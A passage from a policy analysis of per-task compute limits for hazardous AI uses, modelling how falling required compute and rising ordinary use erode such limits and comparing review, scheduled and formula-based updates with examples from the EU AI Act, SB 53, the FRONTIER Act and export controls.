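These curves probably overstate the useful budget for someone without a reliable way to check answers. They count a task as solved if the model submits a correct answer at any point, so they can never fall. When AISI scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most tests. On the hacking exercises, models got automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded, so some of the improvement at large budgets may have come from repeated guesses.

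Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every release period, which count against Tillman's account, although the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time. His curves combine scores from different models, mostly on exam-style questions, so a flat curve doesn't show that a single model would stop improving if given more tokens. The curves do suggest that the useful token budget is growing but still has a limit on many tests.

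If a model can't benefit from reasoning beyond N, a developer might assure a regulator that testing it at N shows nearly everything longer reasoning can add. Extrapolation weakens that assurance, because a user with more money may reach capabilities that appeared neither in training nor in the safety tests. Tillman expects high ceilings on useful reasoning to be easiest to achieve where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cyberattacks, and expects teams of agents and better handling of long texts to raise them further. A cap on compute would then prevent more work, both dangerous and legitimate, than it would for an older model.

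### When ordinary and hazardous use overlap

Suppose the 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP task in the worked example is hazardous, and that a heavy but ordinary task now uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A limit anywhere between those amounts separates them today. If the hazardous task's required compute falls by a factor of g each year, and ordinary use rises by a factor of r from its starting level U₀, they meet after

**t = ln(C₀ / U₀) / ln(g × r)**

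With g and r both equal to 3, the time is ln 100 / ln 9, or about 2.1 years:

| Years from now | Heavy ordinary task | Hazardous task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| 1 | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 3 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

The only fixed limit that separates the hazardous task from heavy ordinary tasks for the whole 2.1 years is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the lines cross. A limit of 10¹⁷ would miss the hazardous task after 7.6 months and would begin to catch heavy ordinary tasks after about 3.6 years. After the lines cross, any limit low enough to catch the hazardous task also catches heavy ordinary work, so moving the limit can change whether the error is missing the former or catching the latter, but it can't restore the separation.

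The date depends on all three assumptions:

| Change to the example | Time until the overlap |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.1 years |
| Ordinary use stays constant | 4.2 years |
| Ordinary use rises 18-fold per year | 1.2 years |
| Required compute falls 1.5-fold per year | 3.1 years |
| Required compute falls 8-fold per year | 1.4 years |
| Hazardous task starts at 10 times ordinary use | 1 year |

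A threefold rise in ordinary use is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for frontier models, which measures price rather than operations. Because chips get cheaper, a threefold rise in price could mean nearly a fourfold rise in operations. But the range tracks the best model available at each date, and many customers use cheaper ones, so typical use may rise more slowly.

The hundredfold starting gap is the weakest assumption. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP is 10,000 tokens, about one answer with a moderately long reasoning chain. If ordinary work includes long agent runs, it may already use as much compute as some hazardous tasks. AISI's simulated network attack took a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Evaluators typically allow up to about 16 million for a single software repair on SWE-Bench Pro, and the MirrorCode run used up to a billion. These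 are test budgets rather than records of customer use, and the models may differ in size, but they suggest that a limit low enough to block the attack would probably also block large software projects.

The overlap would also begin gradually, because ordinary tasks vary in how much compute they use. If one heavy task in a hundred uses ten times the typical amount, those tasks would use as much compute as the hazardous one after about a year, while most heavy tasks would still use much less.

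The two amounts would never meet if g × r were 1 or less, which could happen if people kept doing the same ordinary tasks with more efficient systems. With g at 3, ordinary use would also fall threefold a year and the gap would remain a hundredfold, but the limit would have to fall too. AISI's figures are evidence against this, since agents are taking on longer tasks, which use more tokens. The gap could also last if the hazardous task became harder. If networks became better defended each year, for example, the extra compute needed to attack them could offset some or all of the efficiency gains. A hazardous task with a fixed solution, such as a known method for making a dangerous substance, would not become harder in this way.

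## Changing the limit by review, schedule or formula

A per-task limit can separate hazardous work from ordinary work as long as the two use different amounts of compute and someone keeps lowering the limit in time. A legislature could have an official body review the limit, write a schedule of declining limits into the law, or prescribe a formula and have an agency supply new measurements. Each method needs a *safety margin*, meaning that the limit starts below the compute the hazardous task requires, because that requirement keeps falling between changes to the limit.

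### The margin a review needs

Suppose an agency measures required compute on 1 January 2027 and needs six months to make a rule, so the limit takes effect on 1 July. It measures again on 1 January 2028, and the replacement takes effect that July. The limit based on the 2027 measurement therefore has to stay below required compute for 18 months after the measurement. If T is the time between reviews and d is the delay in making the rule, both in years, required compute will have fallen to C₀ / g^(T + d) by then. The margin must be at least

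**C₀ / L = g^(T + d)**

| Timetable | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 8 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months, 1 month's delay | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Every year, 6 months' delay | 1.8 | 5.2 | 23 | 47 |
| Every 2 years, 6 months' delay | 2.8 | 16 | 181 | 609 |

The evidence for short reasoning tasks supports a central value of about 3 for g, with 13 as a stress test. In the worked example, where the hazardous task takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a limit reviewed yearly would need to be about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP if g is 3 and 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP if g is 13. A model with 100 billion active parameters could process about 190,000 tokens under the higher limit and 21,000 under the lower one. A million-token agent run takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP if the provider reuses 95% of the text, so it would fit under the higher limit but exceed the lower one.

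The margin burdens ordinary users. Every harmless task that uses more compute than L but less than the hazardous task is over the limit only because the agency can't act faster. This burden matters more for a cap than for a trigger.

A large margin may also be impossible. If heavy ordinary tasks use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP today and their compute triples every year, they would pass the lower limit about eight months after the measurement, or two months after the limit took effect.

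The formula assumes a smooth decline and an accurate starting measurement. An agency that might overestimate C₀ by 30% should multiply the margin by 1.3. Sudden drops are a bigger problem, because a sixfold saving in operations, as large as the token saving OpenAI got by changing the software around GPT-5.6 Sol, would use up a margin of 5.2 in a day.

An agency could also review the limit whenever a new system comes close to doing the hazardous task within it, instead of on a fixed date. The interval T then nearly disappears, but the delay remains. If rule-making takes six months, the agency would have to start when the remaining margin was still 1.7 if g is 3, or 3.6 if g is 13. It would also have to test new systems continuously, including software changes that nobody announces as a new model.

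### Legal powers to change existing thresholds

No official has yet had to revise a per-task limit, but several laws and bills say how officials may revise a training threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any such threshold include a way to update it. Lawyers at Cravath (2026) warn that legal definitions based on FLOP may not be sustainable as training becomes more efficient.

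Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission would use a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

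The article lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold, but it sets no date for a review and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, no automatic formula. Without a maximum time between reviews, nobody can calculate a margin that is sure to last until the next one. The same paper cites a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in which Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. Periodic review would add the schedule that the article lacks. The higher threshold would focus the rules on the largest models, but it would not address models that reach the same capability with less training.

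California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which now starts at 10²⁶ operations. The department must consider, among other things, how early a developer could tell that the definition will cover its model. But only the legislature can change the number, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so even if the legislature acted on a recommendation at once, the change would come about a year later. A per-task limit on this timetable would need a margin of 9 if g is 3, and 169 if g is 13.

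The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has the most detailed update clause of any proposed federal law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review that threshold at least every two years. Any change would require public comment and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule.

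The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose the threshold that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But it only allows the Under Secretary to raise the threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the power in the same way. If better algorithms made models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

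Letting an official only raise a threshold makes some sense when the threshold is meant to cover only the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing. For a per-task limit aimed at a fixed capability, it would rule out lowering the limit, which is the only change that efficiency gains make necessary. Even if the official could lower the limit, a review every two years and a 180-day wait would require a margin of about a factor of 16 when g is 3, not counting the months spent on public comment.

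The bill does give the Secretary of Commerce a faster way to act if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding. Such orders could stop a particular model while officials revised a limit, but each order needs evidence about the model concerned, and they would not help with a capability that spreads across many models.

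The reviews would need enough staff and money to happen on time, and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on this point. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, so a state probably couldn't make up for a slow federal review by tightening its own threshold. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that this restriction is aimed at.

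### Export controls on computers

The United States has revised the computing threshold in its export controls many times. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, the threshold was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in these countries and higher for civilian buyers.

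In late 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the government of any sale to these countries above 2,000 MTOPS. It let the President change that number, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. In 2000, it cut the wait to 60 days. The threshold for military buyers then rose quickly:

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| Announced July 1999 | 6,500 |
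| Announced February 2000 | 12,500 |
| Announced August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold didn't change for three and a half years, and then presidents raised it five times in two and a half years. By 1999, it was so low relative to new computers that Apple advertised a desktop, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under export controls. The waiting period added to the delay. The notification threshold announced in July 1999 took effect in late January 2000, about a week before the White House announced the next increase. The threshold needed changing about twice a year, but the procedure was designed for occasional changes.

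The unit of measurement also went out of date. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to control computing power, partly because buyers could link many smaller computers together. In April 2006, after an international agreement the previous December, the government replaced MTOPS with *adjusted peak performance*, which counts 64-bit floating-point operations per second and weights them by type of processor. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

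Replacing the measure therefore took more than five years from the auditors' warning, much longer than any single change to the number. A per-task limit could face the same problem if designs such as looped transformers became common, because a new counting method is harder to agree on than a new number.

These revisions raised the threshold because, as ordinary computers got faster, a fixed threshold restricted more and more ordinary sales. Each increase relieved manufacturers of a burden, so they had strong reason to support it. Efficiency gains require a per-task limit to be lowered instead. Customers who had been under the limit would have strong reason to oppose each reduction, since it would place new duties on them.

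Export controls on AI chips are one example of tightening a limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia then sold versions with slower communication, which stayed outside the rule. In October 2023, the government dropped the communication test and added one based on processing power per unit of chip area. So officials can tighten a technical threshold within about a year when they see a clear way around it. But this change mainly affected a few chip companies and foreign buyers, while lowering a per-task limit could affect millions of domestic users.

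### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

A dispute in late 2026 shows that it can be hard to agree even on whether to raise or lower a threshold. In June, Anthropic published a policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which would require outside testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026). The company later circulated a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft turned the framework's ideas into legislative language.

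David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the number the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He objected again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the cutoff is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

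A rough calculation supports part of this. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which is far more than an individual could afford but affordable for a well-funded start-up. If chips deliver 30% more operations per dollar each year, the same training would cost about $6 million after three years. More developers would then cross the threshold, even if none of them came closer to the frontier.

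A higher threshold would not necessarily be as safe. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could by then be using 100 times less training compute than frontier models, but it would be no less dangerous than today's 10²⁶ FLOP model unless society had improved its defences.

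Sacks's objection is a good one if the purpose is to regulate the few companies building the most advanced systems, which requires a threshold that rises with the frontier. If the purpose is to catch any model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so whoever sets the update rule has to pick one.

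A law can reduce the burden on small developers without raising its compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers must hire a licensed outside evaluator once they reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A per-task limit could use similar tests to exempt small providers, but the exemption would also cover a small group that used an efficient model for something dangerous.

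Supporters of stronger regulation criticised the same draft for different reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it "remarkably rigid" because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to rewrite the clause on state laws, which the company called "not precise enough".

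A compute limit that only Congress could change would be just as rigid. It would give companies considerable legal certainty, since they could plan around it for years, but no one could count on Congress to review it regularly. Letting an agency change the limit shortens the delay but also gives companies and campaigners another chance to lobby at every review.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, tried to account for efficiency gains in its definition of covered models. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have kept pace with better algorithms without any official changing a number. But a developer would have had to predict its model's performance to know whether the law applied, which is much less certain than estimating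 compute. The legislature passed a version that dropped this test and let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

### A decline scheduled in advance

A schedule removes the delay between measuring and acting, because the law sets the limit for each future date in advance. The emissions cap in the EU's carbon market similarly falls by a set amount each year, and legislators have twice made the yearly reduction steeper. Companies can plan for such a schedule, and each reduction takes effect without a new political argument.

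Suppose the law divides the limit by a every year, while required compute actually falls by a factor of g. If the margin at the start is m, then after t years it is

**m × (a / g)ᵗ**

When the schedule matches the true rate, the margin never changes. When g is larger than a, the margin shrinks to 1 after

**t = ln m / ln(g / a)**

If the schedule assumes a rate of 3, the true rate is 13 and the starting margin is 2, the limit fails after ln 2 / ln(13/3) years, or about 5.7 months. A fixed limit with the same margin would last 3.2 months, so the schedule adds only two and a half months. If the true rate is 8, the scheduled limit lasts 8.5 months.

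A schedule can also lower the limit too quickly. If it assumes that required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year but the real factor is 1.5, the margin grows from 2 to 8 in two years, and the limit affects a lot of ordinary work without adding any safety. A schedule that assumes a factor of 13 would be worse for users, because the margin would grow to about 150 over the same period.

Larger steps also require a larger margin. If the limit falls threefold each 1 January to match the yearly fall in required compute, the margin must be at least 3 just after each reduction, even if the scheduled rate is exactly right, because required compute will fall threefold before the next one. Monthly steps of about 9% need almost no extra margin. A provider can automate monthly changes, but a customer with a long-running project might find that a job permitted in March exceeds the limit in April.

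Lobbying over a schedule happens mostly before the law passes, when companies argue about the assumed rate. Afterwards, anyone who opposes an upcoming reduction has to persuade the legislature to cancel it, which is harder than persuading an agency to postpone a review. That makes a schedule fairly resistant to pressure, but it also makes a wrong assumed rate hard to correct. Estimates of g for reasoning tasks range from 1.5 to 8, and there is no reliable estimate for long agent tasks, so a schedule that legislators can't easily change is a poor choice by itself.

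### A formula re-estimated at intervals

Under a formula, the law fixes the method of calculation and an agency supplies the measurements. A simple version would be

**new limit = measured required compute / (s × ĝ^(T + d))**

where ĝ is the latest estimate of g, and s is an additional factor for measurement errors and sudden drops. The agency doesn't have to justify each new number from the beginning, so it might publish a limit a month after measuring. If it measured every three months, the margin would need to cover only four months of progress, or a factor of 1.4 if g is 3 and 2.4 if g is 13. These are the margins for a smooth decline, before multiplying by s.

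Frequent measurement also makes errors in g less harmful. An agency that assumed g was 3 when it was actually 13 would set its margin at 1.4 instead of 2.4. With s set at 2, the total margin would be 2.9, which would still last until the next update. Under a yearly review, the same mistake and the same s would give a total margin of 10.4 when 47 was needed.

| Rule | Margin needed if g = 3 | Margin needed if g = 13 |
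|---|---|---|
| Yearly review, 6 months' delay | 5.2 | 47 |
| Schedule that assumes g = 3, unchanged for 3 years | Just above 1 | 81 |
| Formula updated every 3 months, 1 month's delay | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The schedule's figures assume that the limit falls continuously. The schedule needs the smallest margin when its assumption is right and the largest when it is wrong. The formula does reasonably well in both cases.

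Measurements taken close together give an unreliable estimate of g. Suppose the true rate is 3 and the agency compares two measurements taken six months apart, each of which could be wrong by 30% in either direction. Its estimate could be anywhere from 0.9, which would mean required compute was rising, to about 10. If the measurements are two years apart, the range narrows to between 2.2 and 4.1. But a two-year average would be slow to reflect an acceleration, which is when a larger margin is most needed. The law could use the longer average and set a minimum for ĝ.

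The formula might also allow the limit to move only downward, the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's rule. The compute needed for a given capability doesn't normally rise, because people don't forget how to run an efficient system. An apparent increase is usually a measurement error, although a real one could occur if a provider withdrew its most efficient model and nobody else had a copy. Under a strict downward rule, a single measurement that was too low would lower the limit permanently, so the agency would need a way to correct errors.

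A formula reduces legal certainty. Companies know the method but not next year's number, and a sudden breakthrough could cut the limit severalfold with a month's notice. The law could cap each reduction, for example at a factor of 3 per quarter, but after a larger breakthrough the hazardous task could be done within the limit until the next update. Lobbying would shift to technical questions such as which systems to test, how to count reused text and what success rate to require. These questions attract less public attention than a number like 10²⁵, and the companies that know the answers have an interest in them. A company could also keep its most efficient methods out of the agency's tests.

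A schedule with measured corrections would avoid some of these problems. The limit would fall along a published path, and the agency would intervene only when a quarterly test showed that the margin had dropped below a threshold, such as 1.5. In the earlier example, with an assumed rate of 3, a true rate of 13 and a starting margin of 2, the margin would be about 1.4 at the three-month test. If the agency corrected the limit a month later, the margin would have fallen to 1.2, but the limit would not yet have failed. Companies could rely on the path unless progress was much faster than expected. The agency would still need to be able to test the hazardous capability every few months, which raises the problems of tying a limit to test scores.

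### When lowering the number no longer works

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, argues that governments cannot keep lowering a compute limit indefinitely. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a regime that prohibits training above a compute threshold and monitors large clusters of AI chips. When better algorithms make it possible to train dangerous models below the threshold, governments have to lower it. As the threshold falls, the runs they want to prevent fit on smaller and smaller clusters, so they have to find and monitor more of the world's chips. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, he says, controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

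His rates give a rough idea of the time available. A card that sustains 4 × 10¹³ operations per second performs about 10²¹ in a year. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁴ FLOP today, that requirement would have to fall a thousandfold before one card could train the model in a year. This would take about six years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and less than two if it fell 60-fold. Both figures leave out improvements in the cards.

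Barnett proposes slowing the efficiency gains as well as lowering the threshold. He thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research, ideally only research that increases general capabilities. Slower gains would let an update rule use a smaller margin. A yearly review with a six-month delay needs a margin of 1.8 if g is 1.5, compared with 5.2 if g is 3. But he acknowledges that such restrictions are hard to verify and would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves. The restrictions would also deny everyone the cheaper AI that better algorithms provide. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and he recommends preparing early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

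The argument is about training, but it is stronger for inference. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The worked example's 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would take one data-centre chip a little over eight minutes at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, although the model's weights might need the memory of several chips. A per-task limit therefore starts close to the point where Barnett expects control through hardware to fail.

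He does suggest that if dangerous inference needs a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. The largest published agent runs offer little support for this. A billion-token run by a model with 100 billion active parameters takes between 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, depending on how much text the provider reuses. At the same speed, one chip would need between seven hours and six days. A single user's run would use the hardware much less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed per chip, eight chips could finish it in nine hours to about a week.

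A lower limit can still bind companies that run models in their own data centres and keep records of each request. Barnett says his measures matter less to governments willing to accept lower assurance, and a reporting rule for cooperative providers is one such case. For someone running a downloaded model on private hardware, a lower limit changes what is legal but does not prevent them from exceeding it.

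## Tying the limit to a measure of capability

An *indexed* limit moves with a published measurement, much as many pensions rise with consumer prices. If the law sets the limit by dividing the compute a dangerous task requires by a safety margin, the limit depends on how an agency measures that compute. The agency could test systems directly, which is accurate but laborious, or use a substitute such as the price of AI services, a general capability score or how well a model predicts text. Substitutes are easier to obtain, but they can diverge widely from the compute the task requires.

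### Testing systems every quarter

An agency would first choose a target score and a set of reference tasks that need the same skills as the hazardous task. Suppose it writes 200 tasks and sets the target at 80%. It gives a system the same compute budget for every task and raises the budget until the system solves 160 of them. It does this for every available system and takes the lowest successful budget as the required compute. It then divides that figure by the margin, publishes the result as the new limit, and repeats the process every three months.

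With the earlier margin of 2.9 for quarterly updates, a year in the worked example might go like this:

| Test | Cheapest system found | Required compute | Limit from the following month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original system | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| April | Same model, shorter reasoning | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| July | No improvement | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| October | Smaller distilled model | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

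The distilled model needs slightly less compute for the hazardous task than the limit in force when it came out. The compute required had fallen threefold between two tests, which eliminated the whole margin, so until November anyone could use the model for the task without crossing the limit.

Reference tasks also become less useful over time. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. This ceiling is less of a problem for an indexed limit, because the agency only needs to know the least compute required to reach 80%. Leaked questions are a more serious problem because they can make the limit fall too far.

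The agency would therefore have to replace its tasks regularly and run the old and new sets side by side for one quarter. If the old set requires 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the new one 10¹⁷, the agency can either link the two series, scaling the new results to match the old, or reset the limit to fit the new tasks. Linking avoids a sudden fivefold rise in the limit. But if the new tasks resemble the hazardous one more closely, linking preserves the old set's error.

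### Finding the cheapest method

Developers know best how to run their systems on less compute, but they have little reason to search hard for more efficient settings, because a lower limit would restrict their customers. A public body such as AISI doesn't have this conflict of interest, though it knows less about each system. It could run the tests itself, require developers to disclose their most efficient settings, and pay a bounty to anyone who reaches the target with less compute.

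However long the agency searches, it learns only that the required compute is no higher than the lowest figure it has found. A law would therefore have to specify how much searching is enough. Suppose the agency tries 20 models at five effort levels with four search methods each, or 400 combinations. Running each combination on 200 tasks at 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per task takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the earlier chip speed and rent of $2 an hour, this costs about $22,000. For agent runs of 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same search would cost between $1.1 million and $22 million every quarter, not counting staff or the providers' profit margins.

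When many systems are tested, some are also likely to pass by luck. Suppose 40 systems would each solve 76% of such tasks on average. Each has about an 11% chance of solving 160 out of 200, so at least one will almost certainly reach the target. If every system that passes must repeat the test on 200 fresh tasks, the chance that any of the 40 passes twice is about 37%. Requiring a third pass would cut that chance to about 5%.

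The method that uses the least compute may also be secret. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, says that Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is far more capable than anything the company sells. A test of public systems would miss any efficiency gains in these models. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has proposed placing outside auditors inside AI companies to check models that outsiders can't use.

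Auditors who find a method that uses less compute may not be able to publish it. The evaluation group METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. An agency could likewise publish a lower limit without describing the method that prompted it. But rivals could still infer roughly how much compute the method saves, and the companies subject to the limit could not check the agency's work.

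Lowering the limit for everyone because of one company's secret method may also be unnecessary. Until others discover or steal the method, only that company can use it to do the hazardous task under the old limit. Lowering the limit for that company alone would restrict far fewer users, but the agency would need to learn quickly when the method had spread.

### Zhu's price index

A legislature might prefer an index already calculated from public data. A price index is the obvious candidate, but statisticians have to decide how to treat improvements in quality. Zhu compared two approaches in a November 2026 study. A *matched-model* index tracks each model's price after it goes on sale, without comparing the model to those it replaces. A *hedonic* index estimates the price of a given level of capability at each date, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut.

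A small example, loosely based on an illustration in the study, shows the difference:

| Quarter | New model | Capability | Launch price | Price per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | B | 2 | $9.50 | $4.75 |
| 3 | C | 4 | $9.00 | $2.25 |

If each model's price falls by 1% per quarter after launch, the matched-model index falls by about 2% between the first quarter and the third. The price of a unit of capability falls by 78%. Zhu's regression doesn't assume that twice the capability is worth twice the price. It estimates the relationship from the models on sale:

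**ln(price) = α + β × capability + monthly effect**

Here β measures how much more a capable model costs, and the monthly effects trace the price of constant capability over time.

Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and combined it with 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, fell by 7% a year. The hedonic index, which adjusts prices for capability, fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models.

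The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so a limit tied to it would not have changed during those seven months, even if required compute was falling.

Benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly, and the estimated rate depends on how Zhu handled the error. His main method draws 20 possible capability values for each model from the range that fits its scores. A second method, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. The third treats each best estimate as exact. He then repeated all three without six benchmarks that he suspected of contamination:

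| Method | Yearly fall, all benchmarks (logs) | Without the six suspect benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data, so the plausible yearly fall ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, not counting statistical error.

The six suspect benchmarks came from an audit of the ten that link older models to newer ones on his scale. He could check nine of them for differences between models released in different years, after allowing for overall capability. Six showed such differences. Training newer models on the benchmark questions could explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

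A scale can rank models correctly and still be a poor basis for an index. Removing the six hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two scales, but it lowered the estimated rate by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 with exact estimates. Under the main method the drop was only 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. The rate could change this much because the new scale implied a weaker link between capability and price. With exact estimates, one standard deviation of extra capability added 0.48 to the log price instead of 1.00, so the same improvement in models counted for about half as much.

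Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Two of his three versions of the index rose and one fell, but no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The data come from a single measurement of token use and cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI used to trace the lowest cost of a given performance. He says the data can't test Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall.

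### What the choice of index does to the limit

Zhu's index tracks list prices per token across the whole market, while Epoch AI's estimate tracks the lowest cost per question. Zhu also found that the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell by 0.46 a year in logs, close to his main result.

A log rate of 0.51 a year means that prices fall by a factor of e^(2 × 0.51), or 2.8, in two years. Suppose the limit starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP and falls at the same rate as the chosen index. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, it would allow this many tokens after two years:

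| Index | Fall in two years | New limit | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 1.15-fold | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 435,000 |
| Zhu's lowest estimate | 2.0-fold | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 250,000 |
| Zhu's main estimate | 2.8-fold | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 180,000 |
| Zhu's highest estimate | 5.9-fold | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 84,000 |
| Threefold per year | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 56,000 |
| 13-fold per year | 169-fold | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3,000 |

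If required compute falls threefold a year from 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a limit that follows Zhu's main estimate will stop blocking the hazardous task after about 14 months. After two years, a limit that follows the 13-fold rate will be 38 times lower than the task then needs, and many ordinary answers with a reasoning chain will exceed it. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby for the slower index, and they could cite a careful study to support it.

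Neither price series is a good substitute for a count of operations. If a new model needs half as many tokens for a task, Zhu's token price index doesn't reflect the saving unless the model's benchmark scores also rise. Both Zhu's index and Epoch AI's series fall when providers cut their profit margins.

A legal index also needs a rule for corrections. The first version of Zhu's study reported a fall of 0.73 a year, which would lower a limit 4.3-fold in two years. He revised the figure to 0.51 after finding that the final month's data came from a different source, which had created an artificial drop. A company that had stopped a project because of the first figure would want to know whether the correction raised the limit again.

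### Capability scores, reference models and ranks

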